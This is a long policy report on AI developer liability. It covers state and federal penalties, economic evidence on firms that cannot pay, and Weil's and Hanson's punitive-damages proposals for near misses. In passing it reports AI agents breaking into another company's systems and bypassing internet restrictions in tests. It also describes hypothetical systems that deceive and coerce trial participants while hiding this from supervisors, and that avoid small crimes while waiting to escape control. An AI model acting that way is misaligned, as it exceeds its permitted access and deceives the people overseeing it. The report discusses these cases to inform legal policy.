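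| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% for one violation lasting a year | Breach of a duty |

A developer with yearly revenue of $70 billion takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in less than eight minutes. A hundred violations at that maximum would cost it $100 million, or 0.14 per cent of its yearly revenue.

The European maximum fine is much larger because it grows with the company's revenue. But it is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, which would make its maximum fine in 2026 about $390 million.

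In July 2026, Illinois joined California and New York in regulating large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act requires these developers to report on their models' risks, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a proposed federal package would replace the states' frontier safety rules, and that its main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was awaiting a committee hearing.

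None of the fines in the table depends on harm. A California developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or follow its safety plan even if nobody gets hurt. Some duties start with an accident, such as reporting a serious incident, but the fine is for failing to report it.

A regulator can therefore impose these fines before any disaster, but they are too small to prevent one on their own. In the worked example, the developer with $1 trillion to lose saves about $10.3 billion, net of the damages it expects to pay, by choosing its preferred level of care over the higher level society would want. If a law required the higher level and the regulator caught every violation, the fine would have to exceed $10.3 billion to make compliance cheaper. The maximum European fine would be $2.1 billion at OpenAI's reported revenue. The existing laws also mainly require documents and reports, not a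 particular level of safety.

### What American law leaves unsettled

A developer's ability to pay matters only if a court finds it liable. In Weil's view, negligence is the only route to liability that current American law clearly offers, and it may not cover a developer that ran the usual tests. If someone got around the safeguards on such a developer's model and used it for an enormous internet fraud, Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

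Product liability might be easier for victims, because a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts are still deciding whether AI systems count as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed but did not decide who should win.

Another open question is who should pay when a user misuses a model. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says xAI's chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued the company but not the people who requested the images. Her claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective design.

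Politicians disagree on this point too. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools, and it advises Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead let individuals and attorneys general bring product liability claims against developers in federal court. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill, which would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers had reason to know the agents could hack but did not install reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

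These lawsuits concern harm to individuals. A catastrophe would be harder to litigate because many companies and users might have contributed to it, and the evidence might be lost. Weil also points to harms for which nobody could sue, such as AI interference in an election. Victims also could not sue a developer for publishing research that helped a careless competitor catch up, even if this made a disaster more likely.

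The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants states to settle the standard of care by statute. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

### The Illinois liability shield

In 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered Senate Bill 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for harms that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published detailed safety and transparency plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. CBS News reported these terms in *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

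OpenAI supported the bill, saying it wanted states to adopt a consistent safety framework that could become a model for national law, with penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York. Predictable rules do help a company that operates in every state. But the California and New York penalties are at most a few million dollars per violation, while the bill would have removed liability that could cost a developer everything it owns.

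Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company wanted lawmakers to combine transparency with accountability for the most serious harms, and testified for another proposal, Senate Bill 3261. That bill would have required developers to have their safety plans independently audited and to report serious incidents to the state's attorney general.

OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $1 billion in damages, the threshold for the shield, and probably several times more. The argument that the shield gives up little because no developer could pay for a true catastrophe is therefore weak at that threshold. The shield would also have treated some larger accidents more leniently than smaller ones. A developer that met its conditions could owe $900 million for negligently destroying $900 million of property, but nothing for negligently destroying $1.1 billion.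 In the second case, it would still risk losing customers, and it could owe damages if a court found that it had been reckless.

The full Illinois Senate had until 15 May 2026 to vote on both bills. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, not the OpenAI-backed bill.

### The House draft of October 2026

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan also helped write the June discussion draft, which would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

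On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Grande reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. By 10 November they were preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

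Making lawsuits easier would help most with harm that a developer can pay for but might now escape paying for. It could also lead the developer to take more care against larger disasters, up to the limit set by its assets. If the developer in the worked example had a 50 per cent chance of escaping liability, a law that made liability certain would raise its spending on care by less than half and leave that spending far below what society would want.

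## Do firms that cannot pay take more risk in practice?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence comes from economists' studies of chemical companies, oil drillers and shipowners whose accidents could cost more than the firms owned.

### Moving the danger to small companies

Some workplace chemicals cause cancer only after many years. The damages may be enormous, but the employer has had years to put its assets out of reach. It can hand the dangerous stage of production to a small separate company, which may have closed before anyone sues. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in how quickly small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Liability for such hazards became stricter in the early 1970s, and they link the change to faster entry by small companies in risky industries.

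Large companies need not have created these small ones. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, point out that a newcomer with few assets has lower liability costs than a rival that would have to pay in full, so it can charge less and take the rival's business. The comparison may also reflect other differences between firms, such as small firms having less experience. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, warns of this problem in studies that compare industries, states or firms of different sizes.

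Evidence from pollution laws is mixed. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states that introduced strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, though apparently not among the smallest firms. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

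Shipping offers more direct evidence of companies reorganising themselves. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent by 1991. Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, although the rise may have begun before then. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in their own vessels. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel, or at least $100,000 on a cargo of a million barrels. Van 't Veld and colleagues take these events as evidence that companies treat being judgement-proof as an opportunity.

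Oil companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and an unplugged well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that had stopped producing and changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than wells that had not changed hands. Plugging was least likely when the buyer was small. But small buyers also kept more of their wells producing, so some sales probably happened because the buyer could run an old well more cheaply.

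### Pollution after a ruling that protected parent companies

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the US government charge companies for cleaning up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, but the government has claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

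Courts long disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that normal oversight of a subsidiary did not make a parent liable. The ruling gave parents more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the others.

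Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the protection's effect. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, which had about three plants each on average. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different regions. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer waste-reducing changes to their production processes.

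Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated among subsidiaries in weaker financial health, which fits the theory, because a solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up and the ruling makes no difference to its parent. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, as shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 per cent around the time of the court hearing.

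The increase of 5 to 9 per cent that Akey and Appel found is modest, but a separate law already regulated how working plants disposed of waste. Protection from liability might have had a larger effect without that law.

### Texas oil drillers

In 2001 Texas passed a law that, in effect, required every oil and gas producer to have a third party guarantee its environmental liabilities. Most small producers bought a surety bond, under which an insurer pays the state if the producer goes out of business without cleaning up. Producers with poor safety records or weak finances paid more for their bonds.

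Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Producers could not choose their renewal date, which depended on when they had first applied for a licence, sometimes many years earlier. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare similar producers in the same month, some already bonded and some not yet. He compared other outcomes before and after the change.

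| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | From about 10% a year to about 16% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Unplugged wells left by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% compared with Louisiana |

The smallest producers reacted most. Among long-established companies in the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 per cent the year before. In the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7 per cent. Large drillers' water violations did not change noticeably either (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

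Part of the improvement came about because the drillers with the worst environmental records tended to close, and larger companies with better records took over much of the production. In the terms of Shavell's model, the bonds changed both care and activity. The result for blowouts is less certain than the others because Boomhower had only statewide monthly totals, and the comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rules, has a wide margin of error.

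### From oil wells to rare catastrophes

The Texas and Superfund studies support the basic prediction. When a change in the law makes companies pay for more of the harm they do, the weakest ones become more careful or leave the industry, and when it lets them pay for less, they pollute more. Neither study covered the kind of harm people fear from advanced AI. Drillers had enough blowouts for Boomhower to count them by the month, and chemical plants report their waste every year. Researchers can't collect data like this on a catastrophe that happens once in a century, or once ever.

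The studies also do not test the prediction that a company takes no extra care when a harm it already could not pay for becomes ten times worse. Testing that would require comparing companies with similar assets whose worst possible accidents differ greatly in size.

Frontier developers are also much larger than the companies that reacted most. Three in five Texas producers had yearly revenue of about $250,000 or less. Faced with a possible $1 billion accident, a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars will probably behave like the large drillers, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do. But a developer that could cause $10 trillion of harm is in the same position as a small driller.

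### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

Two disasters tested what happens when liability approaches or passes the limits of a very large company.

In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and releasing oil for 87 days. American law capped BP's liability for economic damage at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, but BP agreed not to rely on the cap. By 2018 BP put its total bill at about $65 billion before tax. It suspended its dividend, sold oilfields and other assets for tens of billions of dollars, and agreed with the government to spread some payments over as long as 18 years. BP could do this because it was very profitable, earning about $17 billion in 2009. Transocean, which owned the rig, asked a court to limit its own liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law.

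BP's survival shows that a company with steady profits can pay tens of billions of dollars in liability when working courts enforce the claims. The case also shows that a company able to pay may still be careless. BP had so much to lose that its share price fell by more than half in about two months after the spill, yet a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. Its managers may have underestimated the risk, or may have been rewarded for saving time and money on the well, and making defendants richer would not fix either problem.

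In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of a nuclear power station in Fukushima owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit, whether or not it had been careless, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for the site. The government's estimate of the total cost later passed ¥23 trillion, almost 200 times the required cover.

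TEPCO could not have paid that and stayed in business. In 2011 the state set up a fund to give it money for compensation, which TEPCO and other nuclear operators would repay over decades. In 2012 the state bought a controlling stake in the company for ¥1 trillion. Victims received far more than they would have from a bankrupt utility. Shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, and TEPCO went on repaying its lenders. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, far more than they could pay, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

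TEPCO faced the stricter legal rule because its liability had no cap. But BP's owners paid for the damage their company did, while electricity customers, other utilities and taxpayers paid for much of the damage TEPCO did.

### When a company expects a rescue

A company that expects the state to step in after a disaster has even less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this "charity hazard" and lists it separately from the judgement-proof problem, because a company that could pay may still expect that it won't have to.

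In the worked example, a developer with $1 trillion at stake spent $2.3 billion on care, which left a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If its owners expect a rescue that would let them keep 80 per cent of their investment, they have only $200 billion to lose. The developer then spends $0.7 billion on care and the risk rises to 0.5 per cent, even though its assets and legal liability have not changed.

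How much a rescue weakens deterrence depends on whom it saves. If a government kept a developer's data centres running and compensated victims but cancelled all existing shares, the owners would lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy. But if it also repaid lenders in full, lenders who expected this would have little reason to ask about safety or to charge a reckless developer more interest.

Governments rescue companies they cannot do without, as Japan did with the utility that supplied Tokyo. If ministries, hospitals and armed forces come to depend on one developer's models, its owners may reasonably expect a rescue too. A government's promise never to rescue anyone may not change that expectation, because the government would still need the electricity or the models after a disaster. This does not apply to human extinction, because no government would be left to rescue the company.

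### Would developers hold back anyway?

A developer may not need the threat of damages to be careful. Even where no court could impose a sanction, a disaster would drive away its customers, hurt its reputation and, in the worst case, kill its founders and staff along with everyone else.

Customers can most easily punish a company for harm to themselves. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the people who received it can switch to a competitor. The victims of an engineered pandemic might never have bought anything from the developer whose model helped cause it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore predicts that the market will discipline companies much less for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in finding gaps that insurers could fill, but the distinction between customers and outsiders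 doesn't depend on that interest.

Reputation has another weakness as a deterrent, because the public may not distinguish one developer from another. A serious accident at one company could turn people against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station did. The careless company would then bear only part of the loss, and its careful competitors would bear the rest. In any case, the owners' losses from lost customers and goodwill cannot exceed the value of the company, and the same limit applies to damages.

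Developers' fear of their own death has no such limit, so it is the best argument for expecting them to show restraint. Weil considers this incentive too weak, and an example with invented figures shows how far a founder's own loss could fall short of the loss to everyone. Suppose that a founder values her own life at $1 billion, 100 times the usual figure. A 1 per cent chance of dying is then equivalent to a $10 million loss for her, and she will accept it for any larger gain. If the same event would kill everyone, a 1 per cent chance means 80 million expected deaths, or $800 trillion at the usual $10 million each.

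Counting the other people she and her staff care about helps only a little. Suppose the developer with $1 trillion has 5,000 employees, each of whom cares about ten other people as much as about themselves. These 55,000 people's lives add $550 billion to the sum at stake. In the worked example, the developer would raise its spending on care from $2.3 billion to $2.7 billion, while society would want it to spend $13.6 billion. A founder who cared equally about every person alive would want to spend the full amount. Some founders may come close to that, but lawmakers cannot assume that all do.

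Competition can remove even the founder's reason to stop. Suppose her system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and if she gives up, a rival will finish a similar system with a 0.9 per cent chance. Stopping lowers her risk of death by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 million to her, and the rival collects the profits. If she believes the rival's system is more dangerous than hers, fear of death becomes a reason to build faster. Both founders might prefer that neither system existed, but neither founder can ensure that alone.

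She may also be wrong about the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that overconfidence will be common in a young industry full of venture-funded start-ups, since pessimists rarely start or fund such companies. Competition makes this worse. Suppose five developers estimate the risk from a planned system at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent, the true figure is 5 per cent, and each will build only if its own estimate is below 2 per cent. Their average estimate is right, but only the developer with the 1 per cent estimate builds. Larger damages would not correct its mistake, because a developer that underestimates the chance of a disaster also underestimates the chance of having to pay for it.

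### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused training or testing several times in 2026 without a court order. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

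OpenAI went further in September. After another agent got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Giving up a planned release puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than a published promise would be.

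But companies also weakened promises and kept releasing models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is how racing works, since a company near the front gains little safety by stopping alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called for industry coordination and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), but the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after ending its August hold, even though it had classed the model as its first to reach the Critical level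 of cybersecurity risk.

Liability may have contributed to the pauses. Hugging Face could have sued, and OpenAI could have paid for this kind of damage, so ordinary deterrence should have worked. But the companies also had to reassure customers and investors, and their staff were worried about the technology. The Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into the leading developers before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026). Any of these pressures could have led to the same decisions.

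Boomhower could see the effect of bonds in Texas because some drillers had to buy them months before others. OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow a similar comparison, because they work under much the same American law and both paused within a few weeks of each other. Nobody can observe what either would have done with no liability, or with liability for the full harm. Anthropic's change to its pledge is also hard to interpret. The company might have made it because the threat of damages did not deter it enough, or because it believed that a less careful competitor would otherwise take its place.

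## Can punitive damages for smaller accidents stand in for the catastrophe?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that no court could collect damages for a true catastrophe. He wants courts to charge developers for the risk of one after a near miss, a smaller accident in which an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for but could easily have done far worse. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil describes the award as a way to "pull forward" the liability that nobody could enforce later.

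### The clinical trial example

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The people who deployed the system did not want this, and they could not have been confident beforehand that it would misbehave only on this small scale.

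In Weil's (2024) example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

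That is a very large payment for a $100,000 injury. Weil suggests that legislators could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, because deterrence depends on what the developer pays, not who receives it.

Courts would also need to decide which harms count as uninsurable. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that current policies stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more insurance. Ordinary damages would apply to harms below the limit, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

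### Weil's formula

A system may cause several kinds of accident, and some reveal more than others about the risk of catastrophe. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff also reduce the uninsurable risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

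As an invented example, suppose N is $80 billion and a system could cause two kinds of accident: break-ins by its agents and fraud by its users. Each has an expected harm of $5 million. The elasticity is 1 for break-ins and 0.2 for fraud, so the average is 0.6. The developer can expect to pay about $67 billion in punitive damages for break-ins and $13 billion for fraud. Without the elasticities, it would expect to pay $40 billion for each.

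This gives the developer more reason to work on the precautions that also make a catastrophe less likely. The developer can reduce the total charge of $80 billion only by reducing N. If it prevents half of the small accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, CT falls by half and each remaining accident costs twice as much.

### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He argued that each extreme scenario probably has many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails.

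Hanson would make owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance and set damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' loss, and lawmakers choose M (a sum above zero) and F (a number above one). N has a different meaning from Weil's. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent supervisors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

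If M and H are both $100 million, F is 3 and four conditions apply, damages come to $16.2 billion. A fifth condition would triple the damages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, said he could imagine the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Hanson's formula would leave juries less discretion, because they would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "improving itself" enough to count. But he would welcome a simpler statutory formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

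### An $800 billion award for a $100 million accident

Suppose that deploying a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, valued as before at $80 quadrillion. The expected harm is $80 billion. The same deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing a related accident that costs $100 million. If the developer pays only when that accident happens, the court must award ten times the expected harm, or $800 billion, for the developer to expect to pay for the full risk.

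Weil's formula gives this answer if CT is the compensable harm expected beforehand, which is $10 million here. But he also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, which would be $100 million. With that figure, the award would fall to $80 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $8 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. The clinical trial example has the same problem. If the trial had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the award would have to be $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

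Commercial insurers could probably cover at most $20 billion for one company, which is one-fortieth of an $800 billion award. If a court could collect only that much, the developer would expect to pay $2 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the expected harm. A court could probably collect more after a near miss than after a catastrophe, though, because the developer would still have a working business to sell or divide among its creditors.

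Weil argues that how much harm punitive damages can cover depends on how common near misses are. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only ten, they probably can't deal with the most extreme risks. The example above assumes 100,000 near misses per catastrophe. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent instead of one in a million, there would be only ten, and the award would have to be $8 quadrillion. The proposal therefore covers less of the harm as catastrophe becomes more likely. Weil concedes in the AXRP interview that if a system had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the award would be too large to collect.

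Even an award that the developer can't pay in full may change its behaviour. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 trillion to lose spent $2.3 billion on care and left a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, while society wanted it to spend $13.6 billion. Suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, however much it spends, and courts estimate the remaining risk correctly. If it spends $2.3 billion, a near miss will bankrupt it, and its total expected cost is $103.3 billion. If it spends $13.6 billion, the award is small enough to pay, and its total expected cost is $14.6 billion, so it will choose the level of care that society wants.

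The table shows how likely a near miss must be for this to work.

| What the developer could lose | Lowest chance of a near miss that leads to full care |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 72% |
| $100 billion | 14% |
| $300 billion | 4.2% |
| $1 trillion | 1.1% |

Punitive damages could therefore deter a rich developer much more than ordinary damages do, if near misses are fairly common and courts judge the risk well. But they do little to deter a start-up with only $20 billion to lose.

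A huge award could also make a developer less careful while it waits for the verdict. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a company facing ruin may gamble on a project that could earn enough to save it. He is describing a company that has already done enormous harm, but Weil's proposal could put a company in the same position after a small accident. A developer worth $1 trillion that expected to lose $800 billion in court would have only $200 billion left to protect. In the worked example, it would cut its spending on care for its next system from $2.3 billion to $0.7 billion.

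### If no near miss comes first

Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system waiting for a chance to escape human control would avoid small crimes that might expose it.

Weil replies that some systems will try to take control and fail, and that others will have goals so short-sighted that they have no reason to avoid getting caught. The system in the clinical trial might have no goal beyond finishing the trial. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might, so a developer choosing between designs would still have to consider the risk of a near miss.

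He also points out that punitive damages can deter developers who expect near misses, even if none happens. If a statute announced the damages in advance and developers took enough care to avoid them, no company would ever have to pay. But this works only if developers believe that a near miss is likely. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that punitive damages would not deter a catastrophe that was unlikely to give any warning. For such cases he suggests considering government approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines.

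### Preventing or hiding small accidents

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula is meant to make this pointless by raising the damages for each remaining accident, but that works only while the developer can pay them.

In the $800 billion example, suppose the developer has $1 trillion and reduces the chance of a near miss from 10 to 5 per cent. The correct award rises to $1.6 trillion, but the court can collect only $1 trillion, so the expected payment falls from $80 billion to $50 billion. At 1 per cent, the expected payment falls to $10 billion.

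This could undo the result in the table. If $1 billion of monitoring would reduce the chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the developer with $1 trillion would buy the monitoring and go back to spending $2.3 billion on care. Its total expected cost would be $5.3 billion instead of $14.6 billion. Fewer people would suffer small accidents, but the risk of extinction would be 80,000 times what society wants.

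Developers could also hide accidents, or avoid looking for them. Ramakrishnan argues that any form of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because their own records can help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the companies knew of the danger. He finds this especially worrying for AI, where companies hold most of the expertise and nobody yet understands the worst risks well. Weil's proposal would make this problem worse, because a report on how a small accident could have become a catastrophe would be the main evidence for a very large award.

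### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred. Weil suggests breaking the risk into separate pathways and testing the model to estimate, for each one, whether the system could do it and whether it would if it could. If experts put the first chance at 1 per cent and the second at one in 10,000, the risk is one in a million. Raising the second estimate to one in 1,000 would increase the award from $800 billion to $8 trillion. Weil regards the sum of these risks as a minimum, since there may be pathways that nobody has thought to test.

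He has three replies to people who think this is too hard. One is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and regulators have to make theirs earlier, with less information. That is true, but regulators may not need such a precise figure. A regulator can refuse a licence after deciding only that the risk is above some limit, whereas a jury has to choose a number, and the award rises in proportion to it.

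Weil also says the jury has an advantage because it can see how the system failed. But he wants the award to reflect what a reasonable developer should have estimated before deployment, and he warns experts not to raise their estimates just because an accident happened. The jury can therefore use the accident only as evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

His remaining reply is that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers would then expect to pay roughly the right amount. This fails when awards approach the developer's total assets. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and half of all juries would award $400 billion while the other half would award $1.2 trillion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $1 trillion couldn't pay the larger award in full, so it would pay only $700 billion on average.

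### Recklessness and the constitutional limits

Weil thinks most victims of AI accidents could not prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. Legal economists have long argued for dropping this requirement, since ordinary damages can deter too little even when nobody was reckless. Courts have kept it, and Weil does not expect them to drop it for his proposal. State legislatures could change the rule.

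Ramakrishnan thinks courts would find it easier to punish a developer under existing law. He says a company would invite punitive damages if it defended its release of a dangerous model by arguing that it could not have reduced the risk. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If a jury believed the family, it might find the company reckless.

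The size of the award is a harder problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensatory damages, and the $800 billion award is 8,000 times. At nine times, a court could add at most $900 million for the $100 million accident. The developer would then expect to pay $90 million in punitive damages for a risk with an expected harm of $80 billion.

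The Supreme Court has allowed higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and that the relevant potential harm is harm to the plaintiff. Almost everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe would be outside the case, so a jury could not punish the developer for the risk to them.

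Weil hopes a statute would help, because the Court's limits are partly meant to let companies know in advance what penalties they face. A statute would give them that notice, but it would not necessarily remove the rule about people outside the case.

### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

According to Weil's summary, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation, because it can't deal adequately with very large harms and may change too slowly to keep up with the technology. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and that some irrational developers would ignore the threat of liability.

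Weil replied that liability should be the centre of AI policy, because only the prospect of paying for the risk would push companies beyond known safety practices. In his view, strict liability would discourage a project only when its risks outweighed its benefits. Legislation could settle the rules before the first case, and compulsory insurance would let a more cautious insurer check an overconfident developer.

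He accepts that companies will do too little safety research even if they have to pay for accidents, because their competitors can use the results for free, so he supports subsidies and prizes. He also accepts that liability would have little effect on government AI projects, because governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits and their officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

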